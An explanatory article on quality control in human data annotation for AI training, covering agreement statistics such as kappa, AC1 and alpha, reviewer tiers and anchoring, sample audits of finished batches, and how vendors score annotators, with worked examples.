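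Real projects need each annotator's full error pattern, because people often err in one direction. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) works through an item that two annotators put in category 1 and a third puts in category 2. Category 1 makes up 20% of items. The first two annotators wrongly choose it for 40% and 30% of category 2 items, while the third misses 10% of category 1 items. The probability that the majority is right is only 0.11. Someone who gives the same mix of answers whatever the item shows has no effect on the result, so random clickers do little harm. Even a strongly biased annotator's answers can be informative if the bias is steady.

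Toloka, a vendor that grew out of crowdsourcing, publishes free software for the Dawid-Skene method, so other vendors can easily use it. The software runs at most 100 rounds by default, according to *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid_skene.DawidSkene*.

The main weakness of comparing several annotators' answers is that it can miss errors most of them share. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), the key assumption is that annotators' answers are independent once the true label is fixed. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) similarly requires that errors come from slips and inattention, not from biases tied to what the text is about. The answers alone don't show when this assumption fails. Two people who are each right 80% of the time on a two-way choice agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of items, but so do two people who are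 each right only 20% of the time because both lean towards the same wrong answer. Software that starts from the majority vote will rate the annotators as 80% accurate in both cases.

If a batch consisted of puzzles like the one about Anne, the method would therefore rate the few people who solve them as the worst annotators. With only one such puzzle among a thousand easy items, all five annotators would look accurate, and the method would choose the wrong answer that four of them gave. A milder form of the problem occurs when items vary in difficulty. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a project in which annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names, so they agreed on wrong answers more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

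Labels from outside the group of annotators can break a tie between them. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied Dawid-Skene to two language models' classifications of code comments, and started the estimates from 400 human-labeled items. A vendor can use gold items in the same way, but when annotators share an error, gold items help only if the annotators make that error on some of them.

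### Agreement beyond chance

For a whole project, the obvious measure is the share of items on which two annotators agree. Some of that agreement would occur even if neither of them read the items. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse.

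Scale AI explains the calculation with two reviewers who each accept or reject the same 50 conference papers. Both accept 15 papers and both reject 20, so the observed agreement is 35/50, or 0.70. Reviewer A alone accepts another 11 and reviewer B alone another 4, which means that A accepts 26 papers in all and B accepts 19. If they accepted papers at those rates without reading them, both would accept with probability 26/50 × 19/50 and both would reject with probability 24/50 × 31/50. Scale puts the sum at 0.496 and kappa at 0.405. (Without rounding they are 0.495 and 0.406.)

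Suppose that both reviewers had instead rejected 10 of the papers they both accepted. They still agree on 35 of 50, but chance agreement rises to 0.616 and kappa falls to 0.219 because both now reject most papers. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, though the fall reflects a real difference. Of the papers that at least one reviewer accepted, both accepted 15 of 30 in the original example but only 5 of 20 in the altered version. The lower kappa is therefore a useful warning if the customer cares about the rare category.

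Kappa can mislead a customer who cares about the overall accuracy of the labels, because it can change when accuracy doesn't. Two annotators who are independently right 90% of the time have a kappa of 0.64 when the two categories are equally common, but only 0.25 when one category makes up 95% of items.

Other statistics estimate chance agreement differently. The Brennan-Prediger coefficient sets it at 1/q for q categories, regardless of how often people use each one. Kilem Gwet's coefficient, called AC1 for unordered categories, assumes that people guess mainly on hard items and that such items are rare when nearly all answers fall in one category. With two categories, its chance agreement is 2m(1 − m), where m is the average share of answers in one of them. The three corrections give quite different results on Scale's two sets of reviews.

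| Statistic | Original reviews | More rejections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observed agreement | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Brennan-Prediger | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

A vendor could truthfully report that reliability had halved, stayed the same or improved, depending on the measure it chose. The gap between measures can be larger in real data. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered yes 11.8% of the time when asked whether an AI answer was complete, and their kappa was 0.411 while their AC1 was 0.846. Experts who reviewed AI answers for *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) gave the same verdict on hallucinations 74% of the time, but their kappa was negative because they judged nearly all the answers free of hallucinations. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), graders of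 student work were unanimous on 93% of answers for one criterion, but their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.15.

High raw agreement can also hide disagreement about which items should fail. Surge AI describes two graders, Alix and Bob, who agree on 90 of 100 essays. Both pass 86 of them, but Bob fails 12 essays and Alix fails 6, and only 4 of those are the same. Their kappa is about 0.40. Surge also says, incorrectly, that they could reach a kappa of 1 by passing every essay. Observed and chance agreement would then both be 100%, so the formula would divide zero by zero and kappa would be undefined, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out for the same situation.

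Cohen's kappa handles only two people. Fleiss' kappa handles more by counting the share of pairs who agree, so that a two-to-one split counts as one agreeing pair out of three. Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing answers, which suits vendors because few annotators see every item, and it can treat a near miss as a smaller disagreement than a wide one. It is defined as

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the average disagreement between answers to the same item and Dₑ is the average disagreement between answers paired at random. Appen's *Krippendorff’s alpha* gives an example in which three people rate six AI answers as not toxic, somewhat toxic or highly toxic. Twelve of the 18 pairs match. Alpha is 0.52 if every mismatch counts equally and 0.73 if the order of the categories counts, because all six mismatches are between neighbouring categories.

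Vendors publish thresholds for annotator agreement that are hard to reconcile. Scale AI cites bands from 1977, in which values above 0.4 are moderate, above 0.6 substantial and above 0.8 almost perfect. Appen uses Krippendorff's bands, in which data is reliable from 0.800, tentative from 0.667 to 0.800 and unusable below 0.667, and it advises customers to apply the threshold to the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. Scale's original 50 reviews have an alpha of 0.40, which is at the edge of moderate in the 1977 bands, but Appen would tell the customer to revise the guidelines and label everything again.

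### Objections to agreement as a measure of quality

Surge AI accepts that agreement is useful for simple factual questions, such as whether a comment contains a word from a list of profanities. It raises three objections to using agreement for other work.

People may disagree because their tastes differ. Surge asked five labelers whether two tweets were funny. Three said no to one tweet, and all five said no to the other. A majority vote labels both tweets "not funny", which discards the difference between them and counts two people as wrong for having a different sense of humour. Surge suggests training on the average instead, which would make the first tweet 40% funny, although Surge gives the figure as 66%. Majority votes have the same problem in many preference comparisons. If 60% of customers with a burst pipe want the short answer and 40% want the long one, a developer learns more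 from that split than from the label "short".

Annotators may also coordinate. Surge argues that people who work in the same office and know that the vendor grades them on agreement have an incentive to discuss items and agree on answers. It recommends its own distributed workforce instead, but remote workers can still message each other. The survey by Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves covers collusion among online workers and software that looks for suspiciously similar contributions. Coordination is especially harmful to Dawid-Skene, which would count copied answers as independent confirmation and rate the people who copied as accurate.

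Annotators may also share a mistake, as on the logic puzzle. Toloka's *Why inter-rater reliability isn't enough* gives the example of a picture in which a sign partly hides a distant traffic light. Most annotators overlook the light and agree that the picture contains none, while the one attentive annotator disagrees. Shortcuts also produce misleading agreement. The annotators who picked the longest option in Scale's project for OpenAI would have agreed closely with one another.

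The objections show that high agreement is weak evidence of quality. Low agreement is still worth investigating, because it often means the guidelines are unclear. *ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much clearer criteria help. Three trained experts compared pairs of AI-written research reports and judged which was more logical. With no written criteria, pairs of experts agreed 70% of the time and Fleiss' kappa was 0.37. With general definitions of eight aspects of logic, agreement rose to 79% and kappa to 0.67. With questions, pointers to passages and examples written for each pair of reports, agreement was 82% and kappa was 0.71.

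Kappa overstates the improvement here. Solving its formula for chance agreement gives about 0.53 without criteria and 0.36 with the general definitions, so the experts must have spread their answers more evenly over the options in the second case. If chance agreement had stayed at 0.53, the same rise in raw agreement would have increased kappa only to 0.55. The better instructions still raised raw agreement by 9 to 12 points, but that doesn't show that the new criteria were right, since the guidelines in the burst-pipe example would also produce excellent agreement.

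To find out why agreement is low, Appen recommends recomputing alpha with each annotator left out in turn, and then for each category separately. If alpha jumps when one annotator is left out, that person may be applying the rules differently from the others. If alpha is low for one category, the category may be poorly defined. In its toxicity example, Appen would add borderline cases to the guidelines before hiring more annotators.

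Some disagreement remains after such repairs. In *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026), experts assigned each sentence about procurement to a single category, and their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was about 0.28. The paper attributes this to sentences that fit several categories equally well. A vendor could test this explanation by letting annotators choose more than one category or by asking the same person twice. Asking twice also reveals annotators with no stable preference.

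Vendors acknowledge that agreement between annotators is a limited measure of quality. Scale AI writes that "agreement doesn't inherently imply accuracy" and uses gold items rated by experts to check validity. It compares agreement with the level it expects for the task, which is lower for subjective work. Toloka says that it does not use inter-rater reliability as a quality measure. It weights answers by each annotator's skill, which it measures with entry tests and hidden control tasks, and asks more people when confidence in a label is too low. Appen does not explicitly say that annotators can agree and be wrong, but it combines the agreement statistic alpha with hidden test questions and reference answers settled by experts. When people persistently disagree on a subjective task, it advises customers to keep the distribution of answers.

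### Agreement in recent preference and rubric data

Published agreement rates depend heavily on what the researchers removed before measuring agreement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 40,000 comparisons that NVIDIA bought from Scale AI and, for languages other than English, from the vendor Translated. Three to five annotators rated each pair of answers on a six-point scale, from "response 1 is much better" to "response 2 is much better". Cohen's kappa, weighted so that wide disagreements count far more than narrow ones, was 0.890.

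NVIDIA computed this figure after keeping only the three ratings that agreed most on each item and discarding items where even those three were more than two points apart. Such filtering can produce agreement even among random ratings. If five people flip coins to choose between A and B, at least three of them always match, so keeping the three that agree most gives a kappa of 1. The effect is smaller with six options and real annotators, but filtering still raises agreement. Wang and colleagues list the filtering among the reasons for their high figure, along with strict recruitment and the removal of weak annotators. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which describes an earlier dataset in the series also labeled through Scale AI, reports that the weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after quality assurance, which included removing people who often disagreed with the rest.

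Vendors may also influence how annotators answer. In the HelpSteer3 data, ratings from Scale's annotators cluster around "better", while those from Translated's cluster around the middle. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale trains people, explicitly or not, to give stronger judgments, though they add that the multilingual questions may simply have been easier. The spread of ratings affects weighted kappa, which compares actual disagreements with those expected by chance. Chance disagreements are larger when people use the ends of the scale, which may be part of the reason the multilingual data has the lowest kappa, at 0.857.

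Preference data without such filtering looks very different. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* measured agreement on which answer should win a contest. *Rubricon* (2026) had non-experts check 367 rubric criteria that experts had already marked as met or unmet. *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025) had experts grade mathematics problems on a five-level scale before the problems were included in a test.

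| Source | What people judged | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | Which report is better | 71.4% | Fleiss' kappa 0.428 |
| *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* | Which answer is better | 72.1% | Fleiss' kappa 0.421 |
| *Rubricon* | Whether an answer meets a criterion | 64.0% | Cohen's kappa 0.281 |
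| *WirelessMathBench-XL* | Quality of a problem, in five grades | 32.5% | Cohen's kappa 0.101 |

All four are well below 0.667, the minimum Appen sets for alpha, a closely related statistic. Agreement also varies by subject. In the comparisons of research reports, kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.348 for the arts. The scale matters too. For the mathematics problems, 79.6% of the paired scores were within one grade of each other, but kappa reached only 0.211 even with credit for near misses.

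The paper on research reports treats the 71.4% agreement between its experts as a practical ceiling for any model trained on the labels. Whether it is one depends on why the experts disagreed. Suppose every expert has an 83% chance of picking the better report in every pair. Two experts then agree about 71.4% of the time, and a perfect model would match the majority of three on 92% of pairs. Now suppose that 43% of the pairs have an obvious winner and the experts flip coins on the rest. Two experts again agree about 71.4% of the time, but no model could match the majority on more than about 71% of pairs. In both cases all three experts agree on about 57% of pairs, close to the 57.8% that the paper reports. A majority vote corrects most of the errors in the first case, but more than half the consensus labels are random in the second. Three annotators per pair are too few to tell these cases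 apart, while five annotators on a sample of pairs would begin to.

*JudgmentBench* (2026) uses rubrics from the legal-AI company Harvey and outputs of known quality levels, which allows a rarer comparison between annotators' agreement and their accuracy. Both were modest: annotators agreed with the consensus of the others 66.2% of the time and preferred the higher-quality output 66.9% of the time.

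Splitting a judgment into rubric criteria should make it easier for annotators to agree, and sometimes it does. For *PRBench*, a test of AI models on problems in law and finance, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI recruited 182 professionals to write tasks and rubrics. An independent expert reviewed the finished rubrics and accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid. But when two experts used the criteria to grade AI answers on 101 tasks, their Cohen's kappa was only 0.589. A lawyer can agree that an answer ought to explain the main risk to the client and still disagree with a colleague about whether a particular paragraph does so. The 93.9% is also raw agreement with criteria the reviewer could already see, which is much easier to reach than writing the same criteria independently.

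Annotators agree more on narrow, well-defined categories. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), two experts labeled about 150 sources using written standards they had not helped develop. Alpha was 0.83 for the type of source and 0.69 for a standard that left more to judgment. Expert training can also help. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), experts rated how well AI answers soothed a distressed person, with a weighted kappa of 0.80, but the sample was small and the 95% interval was 0.58 to 0.90.

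A customer who needs reliable scores from a subjective task can also average several people's grades. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, a single annotator's grade from 0 to 4 had an alpha of 0.571, but the panel averages had a reliability of 0.802. The usual formula for the reliability of an average of n people is

nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the reliability of one person, and it gives 0.80 for a panel of three. To reach 0.90, the panel would need seven people, and any bias that all seven share would remain in the average.

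## Tiers of reviewers and audits of finished batches

Vendors compare annotators with one another and also have people they trust more check the work. These reviewers may check every item, only the items on which two annotators disagree, or a random sample of a finished batch. The value of their approval depends largely on whether they saw the first answer before forming their own view.

### Reviewers who see the first answer

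In the cheapest form of review, a reviewer reads an annotator's finished work and approves or edits it. This works well for written answers. A doctor can correct one wrong dose in a long explanation of a drug far faster than she could write a second one, and she will also notice missing parts and guideline violations.

Reviewers who see the first answer tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. They also have a practical reason to approve it, since approval may take one click while a correction takes thought. Their verdict therefore isn't an independent second measurement.

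As an example with invented rates, suppose annotators choose correctly in 80% of the 10,000 insurance comparisons, and reviewers would do equally well working alone. When reviewers see the annotators' choices, they correct 40% of the wrong ones and overturn 2% of the right ones. They fix 800 of the 2,000 errors and introduce 160 new ones, which leaves 1,360. The review helps, and the reviewers do better than they would alone because the first choice is evidence about the right answer.

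But the reviewers' agreement with the annotators is now a poor measure of quality. The reviewers leave 90% of the choices unchanged. If A and B are equally common, this gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, which is "almost perfect" in the bands that Scale AI cites. Two people of the same ability who worked separately would agree on only 68% of the comparisons, with a kappa of 0.36.

A vendor could measure anchoring by planting known errors in the review queue. It would show half the reviewers the first answer and the other half only the item, then compare how many wrong answers each group gave.

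### Blind review of expert problems

In the pipeline Scale AI describes for its PhD-level reasoning problems, one expert attempts each problem. A second expert, the reviewer, solves it without seeing the first solution, to avoid anchoring. If they disagree, they discuss the problem until they reach a consensus. Another person then makes a final check, so at least three people work on every item.

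Blind review works particularly well when a problem has many possible answers. If two experts are each right 80% of the time and make errors independently, 94% of the answers they agree on are right when they choose between A and B. When the answer is a number and two wrong solutions match only one time in 20, 99.7% of the agreed answers are right. The advantage disappears when a problem has one tempting wrong answer, like the puzzle about Anne. Blind review can also miss a flaw in the question, because both experts work from the same question.

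Discussion between the two experts can expose an algebra mistake, but the more confident expert can also prevail. Their consensus is therefore not another independent answer. Scale says that one person often cannot solve these problems alone, so the experts in this pipeline probably do much of the solving together. A vendor that keeps both original solutions can still report how often the experts agreed before they talked.

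Scale's final reviewers flagged 9% of items before the company added a round of model checks just ahead of them, and 1% afterward. The drop could mean that the data reaching the reviewers had improved, or that they checked less carefully because the items had already passed the models. Scale reports no test of how many errors these reviewers miss. It also uses their verdicts as the correct answers when it evaluates its model checkers on its own problems, so any mistakes the reviewers make are treated as correct.

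### Two entries and an expert

Double entry also keeps the first person's answer from anchoring the second person. Two annotators answer separately, and an expert sees only the items on which they differ. Researchers use the term "adjudication" for this step of turning several answers into one label.

In the insurance order, two annotators who are each right 80% of the time would both be right on 6,400 comparisons, both be wrong on 400 and disagree on 3,200. If the expert settles 90% of the disagreements correctly, 320 of them end up with the wrong label, which brings the total to 720 errors when added to the 400 that both annotators got wrong.

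| Design | Agreement between the first two people | Judgments made | Wrong labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One annotator | none to measure | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Reviewer sees the first answer | 90% | 20,000 | 1,360 |
| Two separate answers, then an expert | 68% | 23,200 | 720 |

The design with the lower agreement produces about half as many errors, so a customer who compared two vendors by agreement alone would pick the worse data.

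Of the 720 remaining errors, 400 are comparisons on which both annotators made the same mistake, so the expert never sees them. These shared mistakes increase when difficulty varies. With the earlier mix of 7,000 easy comparisons (95% right) and 3,000 hard ones (55% right), annotators are more accurate overall, at 83%, but they agree on a wrong answer 625 times. All but about 18 of those are hard comparisons. The vendor can estimate these errors only by having the expert also judge a random sample of the comparisons on which the annotators agreed.

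Customers use similar tiers of reviewers. Spotify's *How We Generated Millions of Content Annotations* (2024) gives an example where even experts may disagree, which is whether music plays under the speech in a podcast clip. Spotify measures agreement between annotators and sends unresolved clips to its quality analysts.

*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) describes a test set for which a vendor ran two independent rounds of annotation in every language pair, with different people judging the same segment each time. The customer wrote the guidelines and designed the annotation screen, while the vendor recruited, trained and checked the annotators. A customer that receives both rounds can calculate agreement itself instead of relying on the vendor's figure.

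An expert adjudicator who knows which answer came from a senior colleague may defer to it, and there may be nobody above the adjudicator to catch mistakes. Some projects avoid adjudication by discarding disputed items, but that removes the hard cases. In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) recommend publishing the individual answers along with the final labels, so that others can see what the adjudicator overruled.

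Two people will rarely write the same text, so written work needs a different comparison. Klie and colleagues describe a method they call indirect validation. An annotator receives a relation such as "contradiction" and writes two sentences that contradict each other. A second annotator sees only the sentences and names the relation. If the second annotator calls them neutral, someone needs to recheck the pair. A vendor could similarly check questions written about an insurance policy by having a second person answer them from the policy text and comparing their answers with the writer's.

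### Auditing a finished batch

Reviewing every item is expensive, so vendors and customers also draw a random sample from a finished batch and count the errors. The batch passes if the count is within a set limit. The formula for gold-item tests also gives the probability that a batch passes, with the sample size in place of the 20 test items, p as the batch's true error rate, and i running from 0 to the limit.

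The first row of the table shows an audit of 50 items that allows 2 errors, a limit of 4%. The other rows apply the same 4% limit to larger samples.

| Audit | 2% errors | 5% errors | 10% errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 items, at most 2 errors | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| 200 items, at most 8 errors | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.001 |
| 500 items, at most 20 errors | over 0.99 | 0.18 | under 0.001 |

The 50-item audit reliably rejects only very bad batches. A batch with 5% errors exceeds the limit but is still more likely to pass than fail. With 500 items, the customer rejects that batch about four times in five and almost never rejects one with 2% errors. Batch size hardly affects these figures as long as the sample is a small part of the batch, so the customer learns about as much from inspecting 50 items in a batch of 100,000 labels as in a batch of 10,000. A rule such as "inspect 5% of every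 batch" therefore tests large batches far more strictly than small ones.

Audits of a sample usually miss rare errors, however harmful they are. Suppose that in 20 of the 10,000 comparisons the annotator preferred an answer telling a customer with a flooded kitchen to switch the electricity back on. A sample of 50 has a 90% chance of missing all 20, and a sample of 500 has a 36% chance. The auditor would have to inspect about 1,390 items to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Even if the auditor found one, the batch could still pass under a rule that allows 2 errors in 50. A customer who worries about such errors needs a separate rule that any dangerous label fails the batch, and a search of the items most likely to have dangerous labels, such as those that mention electricity or gas.

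Random samples are also poor at finding one bad annotator. Someone who guessed on 200 of the 10,000 comparisons would add about 100 errors, or 1% of the batch. A random sample of 50 would contain one of that person's items on average. Checking ten items from each of 50 annotators would mean auditing 500 items, but it would show which annotators made the errors.

The table assumes that the auditor recognizes every error, but an auditor who sees the existing labels may be anchored by them, just as a reviewer may. If the auditor notices only 70% of errors, a batch with 5% errors appears to have 3.5%, and its chance of passing the 50-item audit rises from 0.54 to 0.75. With 200 items, the chance is still 0.73, compared with 0.33 for a perfect auditor, because the apparent error rate is below the limit and a larger sample only measures that rate more precisely.

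An audit doesn't improve a batch unless someone acts on the result. If 5% of the labels in a batch of 10,000 are wrong and the vendor corrects only those it finds in a sample of 50, it fixes two or three and delivers the batch with almost 500 errors.

### Common practice in published datasets

Vendors rarely publish their audit plans, but researchers usually describe how they made the datasets they release. Using a list compiled in November 2022, Klie and colleagues examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets. Of these, 314 mentioned human annotation or validation.

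Of the papers with human annotators, 41% reported checking the annotations, and 18% reported an error rate. When researchers estimated the error rate from a sample, the median sample was 200 items. Klie and colleagues found no paper that gave a statistical reason for its sample size, and many samples were round numbers. The median error rate was 6% and the average was 8.27%, so at least half the published estimates would exceed the 4% limit in the audits above.

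Klie and colleagues advise inspecting at least 500 items. The approximate margin of error for 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

so at a true error rate of 5%, a sample of 200 gives a margin of 3 percentage points and a sample of 456 gives 2. Halving the margin requires four times as many items.

Reporting on adjudication was worse: 46% of papers on labeled datasets did not clearly say how they turned several answers into one label. Another 34% used majority vote, 14% had a skilled person decide, and two papers used the Dawid-Skene method. Klie and colleagues rated quality management as excellent in about 25% of papers, sufficient in 45% and subpar in 30%. Subpar papers reported no real check beyond, at most, combining several people's answers.

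A team may have done checks that its paper does not mention, so these figures measure reporting as well as practice. But the survey probably makes practice look better than it is, because it covers leading conferences and fairly popular datasets. The first author alone labeled every paper and rechecked the labels in later rounds, which the team admits is not ideal. Someone rechecking their own work is at least as prone to anchoring as a reviewer. The survey covers academic projects, many of which used crowdworkers. Vendors may well do better because their customers can refuse to pay.

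One of the survey's examples is TACRED, a dataset of sentences labeled with the relation between the people or things they mention. Its makers had crowdworkers validate a quarter of the annotations, then inspected 300 finished items and estimated that about 6.7% were wrong. Other researchers later rechecked every item and put the error rate at 23.9%.

Sample size cannot explain this gap, although Klie and colleagues cite it as a reason to inspect larger samples. At a true error rate of 23.9%, a random sample of 300 should contain about 72 errors, and the chance of finding only 20 is less than one in a trillion. Either the 300 items were not representative or, more likely, the two groups judged errors differently. The first group may have accepted any label that looked defensible, while the second may have applied a stricter or revised definition. In that case, judging 3,000 items by the first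 group's standard would have given a more precise estimate, but the error rate would have been about as low.

### The customer's own checks

Customers can audit deliveries with people the vendor does not control. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025), a Meta dataset for judging whether AI answers sound as if a native speaker wrote them, is a detailed public example. It contains ratings from 1 to 5 in 47 language varieties. An outside vendor supplied annotators for all 47, and Meta separately hired one expert for each of 43 of them.

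The vendor's annotators first passed the vendor's own quizzes, then took practice tests that the researchers had labeled, with a pass mark of 80%. These tests used English examples, so they checked understanding of the guidelines but not the ability to judge humour in Korean. During the work, the experts labeled a subset of the items, and the researchers compared the vendor's labels with the experts' and reported problems back. Whitehouse and colleagues write that having both groups helped them find severe errors and blind spots, but in describing these checks they give no figures for how often the two groups differed or how much work the vendor had to redo.

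In the test set, an expert's rating replaced the average of the vendor's ratings whenever an item had an expert rating. This is reasonable for grammar and local facts, but it is less clear that one trained expert should outweigh three or more native speakers on tone, since the expert's judgment of tone also depends on personal taste.

The project also shows why a customer should test its guidelines before it rejects any work, since it could otherwise blame annotators for a fault in its own instructions. In a pilot covering five languages they spoke, the researchers struggled to agree on whether an answer's tone suited local culture. After they rewrote the prompts and guidelines, the share of paired ratings within one point of each other rose from 75% to 84% across those languages, although it fell from 79% to 71% in Italian.

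When the labels are at fault, the vendor can return the batch to the same annotators or give it to more experienced ones. The customer then needs evidence that someone redid the work. If the vendor keeps resubmitting an unchanged batch with 10% errors and the customer draws a fresh sample of 50 each time, the batch has a 45% chance of passing within five attempts.

Some contracts tie payment to acceptance. Labelbox, for instance, says that customers pay only for data that meets the agreed standard. Such a clause moves the cost of rejected work to the vendor and gives it a reason to find errors before delivery. But the protection depends on how strict the acceptance test is. Under the 50-item audit, a vendor whose batches all contain 5% errors would still be paid for more than half of them. A vendor can also raise its acceptance rate by learning what the customer inspects. If the customer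 checks formatting closely but facts only briefly, the vendor can have its reviewers spend their time on formatting.

### Scale AI's 97% acceptance rate

*Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues, 2018) defines the quality of a task as the extent to which its output meets or exceeds the requester's expectations. By this definition, an acceptance rate measures quality almost directly. But customers can expect the wrong thing or fail to notice when data falls short of their expectations.

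Scale AI wrote in June 2026 that the labs it works with accept 97% of its data on the first pass. It doesn't name the labs, give the period, or say whether the 97% is a share of items or batches. It also doesn't give the labs' criteria for acceptance, which may differ between labs. The phrase "the labs we work with" excludes former customers, and Scale had lost several large ones by then. Scale credits its three levels of checks for the result but gives no earlier rate for comparison.

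If the figure counts batches, its meaning depends on how strict the labs' audits are. Suppose every lab inspects 50 items per batch and all the batches have the same error rate. If the labs allow 2 errors, 97% of batches pass when about 1.3% of the labels are wrong. If they allow 5, 97% pass when about 4.7% are wrong.

If the figure counts items, it could leave out even more errors. If a lab inspected one item in ten, found 30% of those wrong and returned only the faulty ones, it would return 3% of the data and accept 97%. Nothing suggests Scale's data is anywhere near that bad, but the published figure alone cannot rule it out.

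Acceptance can differ from correctness even when a lab inspects every item. A lab may accept data it knows to be flawed because a training run is about to start, or return correct work because it has changed its mind about the guidelines. A lab that had written the insurance guidelines would also accept the label that ranks four paragraphs of policy conditions as the better reply to the customer with the burst pipe.

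The 97% figure is still useful to Scale's managers, who can watch for a drop, and it suggests that current customers seldom find enough errors to send work back. A prospective customer would learn more from the error rate an existing customer found in a blind audit of 500 items.

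## Annotator scores and the decisions they drive

To choose who will label the next batch, a vendor keeps a score for each annotator that combines the results of earlier checks with records of how that person works. Kings Korodi of Techworker Community Africa, a group that organizes data workers, told Arends that accuracy scores, productivity metrics and automated task allocation directly shape workers' pace, income and continued employment. These measures and the automated allocation also affect the data, because a vendor that misjudges its annotators gives work to the wrong people.

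### What goes into a score

Vendors can record six main kinds of evidence about an annotator, and a person can do well on any of them without producing good labels.

| Signal | What the vendor records | How someone with poor labels can do well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test results | Share of gold items answered correctly | Sharing the answer key's mistakes |
| Agreement | Share of items on which colleagues gave the same answer | Guessing what most people will say |
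| Reviewers' marks | Share of work approved unchanged | Copying a reviewer's preferences |
| Time per item | Minutes from opening an item to submitting it | Working with the timer off |
| Behaviour on the platform | Typing, mouse movement, pasting, switching windows | Using a chatbot on another device |
| Signs of machine-written text | Style, or a detector's estimate | Asking a chatbot to disguise the text |

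The simplest way to combine these signals is a weighted average. Suppose gold items count for 50% of the score, reviewers' approval for 30% and agreement for 20%. An annotator with 80% on gold items, 75% approval and 70% agreement scores 76.5%. An annotator with 60% on gold items, 95% approval and 90% agreement gets the same score, but may be better at pleasing reviewers than at the task. A vendor can catch such cases by setting a minimum for each signal.

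The vendor can also set the weight of each signal by auditing a sample of everyone's work and fitting a model that predicts each person's error rate from the signals. The auditors must not see the earlier approvals, because they would tend to agree with them, and the model would then give approvals too much weight.

### A Bayesian estimate of accuracy

Test results need careful handling when there are few of them. Suppose a vendor expects newcomers to be right about 80% of the time, and holds this view as firmly as if it had already seen each of them get 8 test items right and 2 wrong. A newcomer then gets 15 out of 20 gold items right. The vendor adds the imagined results to the real ones, which makes 23 right out of 30, an estimated accuracy of 0.77. In general the estimate is

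(a + r) / (a + b + n),

where a and b are the imagined right and wrong answers, and r is the number right out of n real tests.

Statisticians call the imagined results a prior and the method Bayesian. The prior in this example is a beta distribution, which assigns a probability to every range of accuracies between 0 and 1, so the method also shows how uncertain the estimate is. After the 20 tests, the probability that the newcomer's true accuracy is below 0.70 is still 0.19.

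The prior protects newcomers from a few unlucky items. An annotator who is right 85% of the time has about a 10% chance of getting exactly two of the first four gold items wrong. If the vendor removes anyone who scores below 0.70 from the project, this annotator would be out with a raw score of 0.50 but would stay with the prior, which raises the score to 10/14, or 0.71.

The prior also protects inaccurate newcomers, but only briefly. Someone who guesses between two answers will, on average, score below 0.70 after six items and about 0.51 after 200. The prior's strength should depend on how much earlier recruits differed in accuracy. If nearly all of them turned out to be about 80% accurate, four test items add little information about a new one, and the vendor should include many more than 10 imagined results in the prior.

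A vendor can also include weaker evidence by giving it less weight. Suppose reviewers have approved 36 of the newcomer's 40 ordinary items, and the vendor counts each verdict as a quarter of a gold item. That adds 9 right and 1 wrong, and the estimate rises to 32/40, or 0.80. The lower weight allows for noise in the reviewers' verdicts but not for bias. In the earlier example, reviewers who saw the first answer left 90% of choices unchanged when only 80% were right. The vendor would have to measure that gap and correct the approval rate before using it.

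Old results can also hide a recent decline. If an annotator with 170 right out of 200 starts guessing and gets 10 of the next 20 right, the score falls only from 0.85 to 0.82 with the same prior. If the vendor instead cuts the weight of all earlier results by 5% at each new test, the score falls to about 0.63. But this score relies on roughly the last 20 results, so it also moves more when a steady annotator is unlucky.

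### What vendors disclose

Labelbox gives its annotators, whom it calls Alignerrs, a trust score that combines past accuracy, consistency, task completion rate and the ability to handle complex assignments. People with high scores may get more critical tasks, while those with low scores may get more training or closer oversight. Labelbox also treats people who are consistently fast and accurate as candidates for harder work, and slow ones as possibly needing help. It does not say how it weights the score's components or give evidence that the score predicts errors. Customers who pick their own annotators can see assessment scores, interview transcripts and recent performance on related tasks.

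Scale AI's matching model estimates how well someone will do on a specific project, which makes sense because an excellent programmer may be a poor judge of legal advice. Scale says the model improves with feedback from every project, but that feedback covers only the work people were assigned. If Scale never offers coding work to philosophy graduates, it cannot discover that some of them are good at it. A vendor can reduce this problem by assigning a small share of work at random. Scale does not say whether it does this, or how often the model's predictions are right.

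Surge AI and its subsidiary Data Annotation appear to have published no comparable description. Surge's launch post, *Surge* (2020), promises "an elite workforce you can trust" but does not explain how the company scores annotators. Contrary Research mentions hidden quizzes, which are probably one input to the scores.

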